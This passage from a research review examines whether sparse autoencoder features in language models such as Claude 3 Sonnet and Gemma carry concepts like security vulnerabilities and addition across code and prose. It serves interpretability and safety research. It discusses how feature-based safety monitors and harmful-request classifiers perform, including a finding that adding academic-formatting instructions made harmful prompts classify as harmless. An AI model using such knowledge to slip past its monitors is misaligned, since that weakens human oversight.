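A feature for careless or beginner's code might also have produced these changes, though. All three leave something out, and one of them, the missing line break after the greeting, has nothing to do with security. A better test would use a task in which the unsafe program is longer than the safe one, or a kind of flaw unrelated to memory.

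The team published only this steering example for the feature. They did not report trying to lower the feature to make the model write safer code, or steering with it while the model writes prose. They compared feature steering with a simple difference of averages for seven concepts, but this feature's concept was not one of them, so it is unclear whether the dictionary was necessary for the effect.

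The table applies the three tests from the background section to what the team reported.

| Test | Code | Prose | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires when the concept is present | Yes, but no firing rate | Yes, but no firing rate | Yes, on hand-picked images |
| Silent when the concept is absent | Secure programs in the search, but no firing rate | No result | No result |
| Matching effect when steered | One C program | No result | No result |

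The team doesn't say whether each secure program was a repaired version of a vulnerable one. In prose, the feature might fire equally on any article about computer security, including one that praises a well-defended system.

### The argument from discussion to instances

Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. This requires features to keep their meaning on inputs unlike the dictionary's training data. The response to images is one encouraging sign. Another is that features often respond to both abstract discussion and concrete examples of a concept, as the security vulnerability feature does. The team calls this concrete-abstract generalisation.

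The team hopes this could help detect dangerous behaviours that are rare or have never occurred, since people may have written about them at length. If a dictionary learns a feature from that discussion, and the feature also fires on instances of the behaviour, it could help detect the behaviour when it first appears. The team calls the observations very preliminary, warns against inferring too much from them, and states that the study doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

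The vulnerability feature only weakly supports this hope. The dictionary's training data almost certainly included vulnerable programs as well as articles about them, so the feature's response to code may come from training on those programs rather than on the articles. Researchers could test the hope directly by removing vulnerable programs from the dictionary's training data, keeping the discussion, and checking whether a vulnerability feature still fires on flawed code. The image result comes closer to such a test, although the model itself could already process images.

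A dictionary also needs enough text about a concept to learn a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues compared how often concepts such as chemical elements and cities occurred with whether each had a feature. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of features that ever fire. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion such features to have an even chance of including a danger mentioned once in a billion tokens. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 12 million.

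The breadth of 1M/570621 makes it interesting as evidence of an abstract concept, but can also make it less useful for detecting insecure code. If the feature fires on both vulnerable code and discussion of it, it will fire when the model writes an insecure program and also when the model teaches a student how to avoid writing one. A monitor would need another signal to tell these cases apart.

### Classifiers on translated and encoded prompts

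Later studies tested the more general hope that features recognise a concept in unfamiliar text better than ordinary probes do. None of the three main comparisons involved training on prose and testing on code, so they provide only indirect evidence about the vulnerability feature.

The most favourable result comes from Anthropic. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers that used features with classifiers that used raw activations. Both were trained on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests about biological weapons. The researchers then tested them on another synthetic set, which they had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which turns text into strings that people can't easily read. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts,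 against 0.90 for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original versions of the same prompts.

Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The dictionary that did better on translated prompts had also been trained on data that the team had deliberately filled with biology text, far more than a general dictionary's training data would contain. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings from a lab meeting.

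They also found a flaw in their training data. One feature that pushed the classifier toward a harmless verdict fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count, because in the synthetic prompts such instructions happened to appear with harmless requests. When the researchers added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier classified almost all of the 900 results as harmless. This is relevant to how the team found 1M/570621, because a small set of secure and vulnerable programs could easily contain a similar coincidence. The features made the flaw easier to find, since a person could look at what the influential feature fired on.

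### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the 113-dataset evaluation mentioned in the background section for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. For the feature classifiers, they usually chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, and the feature classifiers did better on only 2.2% of the datasets.

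The researchers made the test texts differ from the training texts in eight datasets. They changed the language in three, altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder versions of grammar and logic tests in the last two. Features often did worse than plain logistic regression on these datasets too, contrary to the wider hope.

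In one of the failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" reached an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Breadth evidently varies a lot between features, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

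Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features had caused the failures. They took the eight most useful features for a task, had a language model rank them by relevance, and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC on changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than changing the texts had lowered it. They concluded that the main problem was that the relevant features did not carry over to the changed texts.

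Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why Bricken and colleagues got a better result. The first is that Bricken and colleagues studied a single subject, which might be among the few where features beat competing methods. The second is a weak comparison. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, and did the same with each number in the raw activations. This makes sense for features but less for raw activations, where a single number usually has no clear meaning. On 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest strengths raised the features' win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the competing methods included a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found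 a strong alternative.

This is a good reason to doubt small advantages for features, but it doesn't fully explain the result on translated and encoded prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to that dataset, and their comparison of pooling methods didn't involve a change of language.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more focused test, on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included ways of disguising harmful requests that were absent from the training prompts. They also included harmless tasks that quote harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. A detector therefore had to distinguish prompts with a harmful purpose from those that only contained harmful material,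 much as a vulnerability detector should distinguish a flawed program from an article about one.

An ordinary probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

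The researchers also trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations to measure how much relevant information the dictionary had lost. With the original dictionary, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A dictionary can therefore look nearly complete on familiar text while missing information that matters on unfamiliar text.

Smith and colleagues are unsure why the features did badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have missed or distorted the right ones. They suspect a mixture of causes. Because of this study and other negative results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for some purposes.

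*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) suggests that the dictionaries are part of the problem. It tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65%, so that figure alone is weak evidence that their features match the model's own. But a language model's activations may be structured differently from the artificial data, and the recovery rate in a real model is unknown.

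### Discovery and detection

The main defence of SAEs is that these studies test them on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for than to detecting a concept a researcher has already chosen. A probe on the original activations has an advantage when the concept is known, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information, but a probe can't be used to discover new concepts. In one successful application, researchers used SAE features to find which qualities of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them.

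Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines for that topic and check the claim without using the feature again. A feature that misses a third of such headlines may still suggest the right idea, but a detector that misses a third of vulnerable programs is a poor one. Peng and colleagues add that SAEs have recently done better on known concepts too, so they don't present the distinction as a strict rule.

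In an online discussion of the Google DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar text, because a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people remove features they recognise as irrelevant. One of the researchers replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, since it suggests they failed to find the right concepts.

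Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model may have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical to it. A feature might capture that concept, whereas a probe trained on human labels would find the human one. Similarly, feature 1M/570621 might represent what the model treats as unsafe, which could differ from security experts' judgments of many programs. It would then be a mediocre detector of vulnerabilities but still good evidence that the model uses one concept for code and prose. The negative results therefore weaken the case for using such features as detectors more than they weaken the claim that the concept is shared.

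Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where researchers lack data that isolates what they want to detect. The concrete-abstract hope concerns these cases. A commenter doubted that they would arise often if researchers put enough effort into creating the data. Even without examples of the danger itself, a researcher could train an ordinary probe on text that discusses it. A fair test for vulnerabilities would use the same articles, some about vulnerabilities and some about other software topics, both to choose a feature and to train a probe. It would then compare the feature and the probe on vulnerable programs and their repaired versions.

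## Addition in programs, written sums and prose

Addition is easier to study than code vulnerabilities, which people can disagree about, because it has exactly the same meaning in every form. A function that returns `x + y`, the written sum 36 + 59 and a story about someone who has 36 apples and buys 59 more all involve the same operation, and anyone can check the answer.

### A feature for functions that add

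Claude 3 Sonnet's addition feature, 1M/697189, comes from the same dictionary as the code error and unsafe code features. Templeton and colleagues found that it fires at the end of the definition of any function that performs addition, and on the function's name when the program calls it. For example, the feature fires on `bar` if the program defines `bar` to return `x + y`, but not if `bar` returns `x * y`.

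The feature also handles functions that call other functions. The team tested a program like this one:

```python
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y

def goo(x, y):
    return x * y

def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)

tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

Here `bar` contains no plus sign but adds because it calls `foo`, which adds, and the feature fires on `bar`. When `bar` called `goo` instead, the feature did not fire on it. The two programs differ by one letter, and both contain a plus sign and a function that adds, so neither can explain the difference in firing. The names don't indicate what the functions do, which avoids the naming problem in the code error examples. This is a much tighter control than the team reported for the other two features.

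The feature also seems to affect the model's answers. When the team asked the model to run code with an adding function, the feature was among the ten with the largest attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. They then set the feature to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model normally answers 2, but this time it answered 3 and explained in English that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

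Steering with feature 1M/697189 can change what the model writes in prose about a program, but every published input contains source code. The team reports no test on a written sum, a word problem or an English sentence about adding, so it is unknown whether the feature responds to addition outside code. Its range within code is also uncertain, since the examples include only addition and multiplication. Python also uses the plus sign to join strings, so testing the feature on a function that joins two strings would help show whether it responds to arithmetic or to the operator.

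### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later model from the company's smallest line. One graph covers the prompt `calc: 36+59=`. To find out what each feature does, they also recorded its strength at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Slightly simplified, the model proceeds as follows:

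1. At each number, some features register its approximate size and others its last digit.
2. Attention carries this information to the equals sign. Features there represent what to add, either roughly ("something near 57") or by last digit ("something ending in 9").
3. Lookup features combine the two numbers. One responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and another to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.
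4. The first lookup feature activates a feature for sums near 92. The second activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
5. Together these favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup features resemble entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs some intermediate step like this because of how a feature adds up its inputs. Suppose the first number $a$ and the second number $b$ contribute separately to a feature's total input:

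$$t(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Here $u(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the two contributions, $c$ is a constant, and the feature fires when $t$ is above zero. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

$$t(1,4) + t(2,3) = t(1,3) + t(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. A lookup feature for one pair of last digits avoids the problem. For example, let $u$ be 1 when $a$ ends in 6, let $v$ be 1 when $b$ ends in 9, let both be 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be −1.5. The total is then positive only when both conditions hold. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can collect the results from several such lookup features, such as those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

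The researchers checked the graph by setting features in the real model to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, but 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are therefore fairly separate, but the graph can't be used to predict exactly which wrong answer will result.

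"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the same features were active when the sum was put in an English question, "What is 36+59?". Asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. The features that respond to talk about addition may therefore differ from those that add, which is a reason to test prose that requires a sum separately from prose that only discusses one.

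### Tables, citations and one line of code

The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also fires in text that contains no written sum. The researchers looked through examples and found hidden additions in them:

| Text | Hidden addition | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical observations | A period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes | Minute 45 |
| A table of business costs | The last cost was about 26 thousand dollars, and costs rise by about 9 thousand a row | About 35 thousand |
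| A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year before the journal's first volume was 1959 | 1995 |

The attribution graph for the citation contained several features from the plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. Replacing the lookup feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. So the model uses this feature to predict the year, and the feature isn't specific to the notation of sums.

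None of these three texts is source code. The researchers did make a graph for one line of Python, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which the model completes correctly with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9. They also supplied the 9 for the multiplication, because other features had detected that the calculation had another step. However, the sum in this line is written as it would be on paper, and the researchers don't report whether the same features fire when a program adds through a function such as `bar`.

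The features found in the two models do different things. Feature 1M/697189 represents which operation a function performs. The lookup feature handles one pair of last digits, after something else in the model has established that the text calls for addition and which numbers to add. The Claude 3.5 Haiku study leaves open how the model does that across such varied texts. A general addition feature could do it for both code and prose, but the two studies together can't show that one exists, because they used different models and dictionaries.

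### What an attribution graph adds to a list of examples

The lookup feature activates on a citation from a chemistry journal, and the graph showed that the citation involves an addition. Without the graph, the citation would look irrelevant on a list of texts that activate the feature. Examples of this kind led Burget to call features leaky. A graph can therefore show that a feature is responding to relevant text even when the text seems unrelated.

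Labels based on examples alone can easily be wrong. The researchers at first mistook a lookup feature for 6 + 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the example texts. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums. No one can list every possible security flaw, so similar mistakes about the code error or unsafe code feature would be much harder to notice.

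Each graph covers a single prompt, so to compare code with prose, researchers would need at least one graph for each form and would then have to check whether individual features match. Researchers can also calculate prompt-independent connections between features. For addition, most of these connections made sense. Elsewhere they were hard to interpret, partly because the calculation can give a strong connection between two features that never fire on the same text.

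Fixed attention patterns are a bigger problem for code. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention, which the graph held fixed. A graph of the program with `foo`, `goo` and `bar` would probably have the same problem. It could show that information about addition reached `bar`, but not why the model looked up `foo` instead of `goo`, which is the step that makes the example interesting. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to include attention, but the open-source tool that Draye and colleagues released in 2026 still holds it fixed.

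Error terms can also hide whether code and prose use the same mechanisms. In one graph, of a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence from input to output passes through features and the rest through error terms. Any difference between the mechanisms for code and prose could be partly in the remaining 20%.

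*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether language models could group and name the features in attribution graphs of sums such as 114 + 405. Of the 1,885 groups, 1,228 were named for surface tokens and only 12 for an arithmetic mechanism. The groups still scored well on standard automatic checks of whether a name fits its features. Because code and prose have different surface tokens, names based on those tokens would make the two look different even when the same mechanism handled both.

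### One problem as symbols, Python and a story

A more direct approach is to pose the same problem in several forms and compare the features the model uses. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small single-author study published on the forum LessWrong, did something like this with sparse autoencoders. It tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B on 241 sets of matched texts, such as mathematics in symbols, in words and in prose. It looked for specialist features, which fire much more on one kind of text than on others. Different forms of the same topic shared few specialist features. In Gemma, 7 of 19 pairs of forms shared none, although the overall pattern of features was more similar within a topic than between topics.

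This suggests that the most distinctive features follow notation, but it is weak evidence about addition, because mathematics is a much broader topic and the study compared Python only with pseudocode. GPT-2 Small failed every arithmetic problem in the author's previous study, so it may have had no working addition mechanism to share. Some similarity figures also differ between the summary table and the text.

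Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) come closest to this question in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, although they studied individual MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems, covering all four basic operations, as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each operation and form, they picked 200 problems that the model solved and ranked neurons in the later layers by how much changing each one affected the answer. They then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. The overlap between the forms was greatest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell when they included more. This suggests that the forms share a small core of neurons, and that the neurons outside it are more specific to each form.

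To test the core, they replaced the other neurons in the later layers with their average activations and measured how well the model still did:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{q_{\text{core}} - q_{\text{none}}}{q_{\text{full}} - q_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $q$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The full model gives $q_{\text{full}}$, a model with all attention heads and MLP neurons averaged gives $q_{\text{none}}$, and the model with the core intact gives $q_{\text{core}}$. If these values were 1, 0.2 and 0.9, faithfulness would be 0.875. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's level with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Averaging only the core quickly destroyed performance, while averaging the same number of random neurons had little effect.

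Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one form but got wrong in another, and copied the core's activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

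This is good evidence that code, symbols and word problems share a late stage of processing, but that stage may mostly represent the answer. For written sums in the largest model, about four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the core neurons concern the result, such as its size or digits, and only a fifth concern the numbers to be added. If the neurons represent the answer, copying them gives the failed run the answer. One could check this by copying them from a prompt to repeat the number 95, which involves no addition. If that corrected the error just as often, the experiment would show only that the forms share a representation of 95, not a way of adding.

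The recovery rates discussed also cover only copying into written symbols, from code or from word problems. They don't cover copying between code and word problems, which would test the link between code and prose directly. A sum in Python uses the same digits and plus sign as ordinary notation, so sharing between code and symbols is less surprising than sharing between word problems and symbols.

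The experiments also leave attention and the earlier layers untouched, where the forms may well differ. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a small set of attention connections carried the numbers to the last token in plain sums but was not enough for word problems or code. A model may therefore process a program and a story differently and use the same mechanism only for the last part of the calculation.

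### Digits and number words

Two other studies from 2026 include no source code but help explain when different forms of a problem share a mechanism. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. The typical model solved 87% of problems in digits but only 36% in English and 7% in Italian.

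For each form, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answer. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between digits and English averaged 0.145, meaning that about a quarter of each set was shared. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

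Individual problems showed a similar pattern. A model's answer to a problem in words was almost always wrong when the neurons for digits played little part in it, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when they played a large part. This helps explain why Naganna and colleagues found so much sharing, since they chose their neurons using only problems that the models had solved, whereas De Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers, right or wrong. How much two forms share evidently depends on how well the model handles both, so a study of code and prose should report accuracy in each.

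Sharing also depends on the task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked five models to calculate expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, in symbols or in words. They also had the models write the same expressions out in words without calculating them. For each task, they found the most important connections between parts of the model. To test whether the connections for one task were enough to perform another, they replaced all other activations with ones from a different problem.

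Calculation in symbols and calculation in words used similar connections. Writing an expression out mostly used different ones, even though the input was the same as for calculating it. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the connections for writing an expression out could also do the calculation reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think this was because they had kept more connections than the task needed, and the separation between writing out and calculating was clearer when they fitted the number of connections to each task.

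The same distinction applies to programs, because a model can recognise that a function adds without calculating anything. Feature 1M/697189 fires at the end of a function's definition, before the program has supplied any numbers, so it probably represents that the function adds. It might also fire on the sentence "This function returns the sum of its inputs", which requires no calculation either. A word problem does require the model to calculate a sum, so a feature could well fire on one and not the other.

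## Bug and vulnerability features in open-weight models

Only Anthropic can examine Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so outside researchers can't run the missing prose tests on its code error and unsafe code features. They can study open-weight models instead, because anyone can download the parameters. Several groups have searched these models for features or directions that indicate incorrect or unsafe code. They found some usable signals, most of them fairly weak, and tested them almost entirely on code.

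### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the small model Gemma 2 2B for features related to correct and incorrect programs. They used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Each prompt contained an English description of the task, three test cases in Python and the line `# Solution:`. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

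The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. At most, the features can therefore indicate whether the model is likely to solve the problem, since there is no bug yet for them to respond to. The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, starts to fire at the faulty token.

Half of the problems served to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest to test the results. To find features that predict failure, Tahimic and Cheng compared each feature's strength on failed and solved problems:

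$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{failed}}-\mu_{\text{solved}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{failed}}^2/N_{\text{failed}}+\sigma_{\text{solved}}^2/N_{\text{solved}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength where it fires, and $N$ is the number of problems. They searched all 26 layers and took the feature with the largest $t$, then did the same with the sign reversed to find a feature that predicts success. For steering they used a simpler score, the share of solved problems on which a feature fires minus the share of failed ones. For the best success-steering feature, this difference was 22 percentage points.

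Before this search, they discarded every feature that fired on more than 2% of a sample of The Pile, to exclude general language patterns. This filter could remove features that span code and prose. A feature for software errors is probably rare enough in ordinary text to pass, but a broad feature for difficulty or doubt might not be. Such a broad feature would be a natural candidate here, because the model has only read the task.

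### An F1 score no better than a constant guess

Tahimic and Cheng report results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of a detector's alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of cases that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The feature that predicts failure scored 0.821, while the one that predicts success scored only 0.504. The researchers conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. They suggest using the failure-predicting feature to flag programs for developers to review.

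However, Gemma 2 2B solved only 29.9% of the problems. A rule that always predicts failure has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2\times 0.701/1.701 = 0.824$, slightly higher than the feature's score.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of always giving the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts failure | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Predicts success | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

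The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116. On these numbers, the failure feature flagged 381 problems, including 113 of the 116 the model solved, so a developer who relied on it would have to review nearly everything. The success feature flagged 96 of the 116 solved problems but also 169 of the 272 failures. This is poor, but better than giving the same answer for every problem.

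The supposed asymmetry between the two features therefore comes mostly from the high failure rate. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common failures are, was about 0.6 for both, so each feature weakly predicts whether the model will succeed.

The researchers also raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. The failure feature's F1 rose from 0.821 at temperature 0 to 0.986 at temperature 1.4, which they take as a sign of robustness. But they measure the feature before the model chooses any tokens, so its strength on a given prompt is the same at every temperature and only the generated programs change. If the model failed on 97% of the problems at the highest temperature, predicting failure every time would give an F1 of 0.985.

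The feature did slightly better in the chat version of the model, which Google had trained further to follow instructions. That version solved 38.4% of the problems, and the feature scored 0.772 against 0.762 for the constant guess.

### Words for "none"

To find out what the failure feature represents, Tahimic and Cheng looked at the tokens whose logits it raises most. Six of the top ten are forms of "none", such as `None` and `NONE`, and a seventh is the Japanese word for it. The other three include a Polish and an Arabic word with no obvious connection, which the researchers see as evidence that the feature mixes several meanings.

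`None` is also Python's name for a missing value. The feature may well span code and prose, and more than one human language, but the concept it represents in all of them would then be absence rather than error. These tokens show only what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Tahimic and Cheng infer from them that the feature activates on signs of missing values, which is a separate claim. A better check would be to look at the texts that activate it, especially English texts with no code.

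### Steering and removing the success feature

Tahimic and Cheng added the direction of the best steering feature for success to the residual stream. On a test set of 388 problems, this fixed 11 of the programs that had failed (4.04%) and broke 17 of those that had been correct (14.66%). In one fixed program, a function that should count characters had returned zero for each of them, and the steered model wrote a working loop. The researchers recommend steering only when another feature predicts an error, although the failure feature does so almost every time.

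The equivalent feature for failure needed about ten times the strength to have its intended effect, and the steered model then repeated the digit 8. The tokens it promotes are mostly versions of the word "eight", so the feature probably has nothing to do with errors.

They also removed the success feature's direction from the model permanently. For every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they made the replacement

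$$W \leftarrow W - W\mathbf{d}^{T}\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, written as a row and scaled to length one. The model can then no longer write anything along that direction. This spoiled 83.6% of the correct programs, against 19.0% when the researchers removed a control feature that didn't distinguish solved problems from failed ones.

The large difference supports the conclusion that the model needs this direction to generate code, but it is much weaker evidence that the direction represents correctness. Without the direction, the model wrote comments or nothing, and the tokens that the feature promotes are spaces, tabs and comment markers. Removing a feature that helps the model start and lay out a program would produce the same result. The control feature came from layer 1 and the success feature from layer 16, so a Python formatting feature from layer 16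 would have been a better comparison.

The control also makes the steering result less impressive. Removing it fixed 5.5% of the failed programs, more than steering with the success feature did. The two interventions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but almost any disturbance seems able to fix a few programs.

Since the prompts contain both English and code, Tahimic and Cheng measured how steering shifted the model's attention between them. Steering with the success feature raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, while steering with the feature that made the model repeat 8 lowered it by 12.7. The share on the English description fell both times. They infer that the model depends more on test cases than on descriptions, and advise programmers to write prompts accordingly. Steered runs alone don't safely support this inference, and comparing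 solved and failed problems without steering would test it more directly.

### Faulty and repaired Java functions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave models finished code to test whether SAE features could distinguish a faulty Java function from its repaired version. They used GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model because other researchers had already published SAEs for every layer of both.

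For each feature $j$ they calculated how much its strength differed between the two versions, on average over $N$ pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f_j(\text{faulty}_i)-f_j(\text{repaired}_i)\right|$$

They kept the features with the largest $\Delta_j$ and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Because of the absolute value, this selects features that bug fixes change a lot in either direction. A feature that is higher by 2 in half of the faulty functions and lower by 2 in the other half has $\Delta_j = 2$, but on its own it doesn't show which version is faulty. The selected features are therefore not necessarily bug features, and the random forest has to find any useful pattern among them.

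The best F1 scores varied a lot between the three datasets:

| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent bugs from GitHub projects | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma |
| Defects4J, bugs from 17 open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| Bugs inserted by hand into HumanEval problems | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma |

Every function appears once with its bug and once without, so a classifier that always answers "faulty" gets an F1 of 0.667. The result on the third dataset is no better. The headline figure of 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, whose test portion had only about 36 functions. Catching 16 of 18 bugs with two false alarms would produce this score. The researchers also tried every layer and various numbers of features, which makes one high score on so few functions less surprising.

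They report that their method beat both standard classifiers, which used the tokens in each function weighted by how distinctive they were, and three fine-tuned language models, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT. On the GitHub dataset, the language models had fewer than 150 functions to learn from, which is very few for models of their size. A probe on the raw activations would have been a more informative baseline, because SAE features usually lost to such probes in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

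In one published example, a function builds the web address of a database. The faulty version adds a slash even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 Small feature fires strongly around the operations that join the parts of the address, close to the bug. But the repaired function joins the same parts, so the feature might respond to joining text rather than to the bug. The Gemma example comes from the model's first layer, where features tend to reflect individual tokens.

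The researchers caution that their features might reflect superficial patterns in the code, such as how often certain tokens occur. They cite a finding that SAEs can produce features that look interpretable even when the language model is untrained and has random weights.

The study didn't test the features on prose, but the GPT-2 Small dictionaries would make a first test easy. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a feature from the same collection of dictionaries under the machine-written label "phrases related to software vulnerabilities". If the label is right, this feature responds to prose about flaws. A researcher could measure whether it also activates more on vulnerable functions than on the repaired versions.

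### What code does and whether it is safe

A faulty function usually does nearly the same thing as its repaired version, so a model could represent a function's behavior well but its safety poorly. A 2026 study of paired C code by Melo and colleagues measured the two separately. In eight open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, its probes distinguished types of flaw much better (a median AUROC of 0.877) than they distinguished vulnerable functions from safe ones (0.648 at best).

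The first task is easier because the type of flaw is closely tied to the function's purpose. Code vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a database query, usually builds a database query, while code with a buffer overflow usually writes to memory. A probe can tell these apart without any information about whether the code is safe. Distinguishing between similar memory flaws was much harder (AUROC 0.58 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B), which fits this explanation.

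The same is probably true of prose. An article about SQL injection mentions databases, and an article about buffer overflows mentions memory. A feature for "database queries" could therefore fire on both vulnerable code and articles about the flaw. It would look like a cross-domain vulnerability feature even though it carried no information about safety in either. Researchers looking for features that span code and prose should expect to find many more of this kind than features for the flaw itself.

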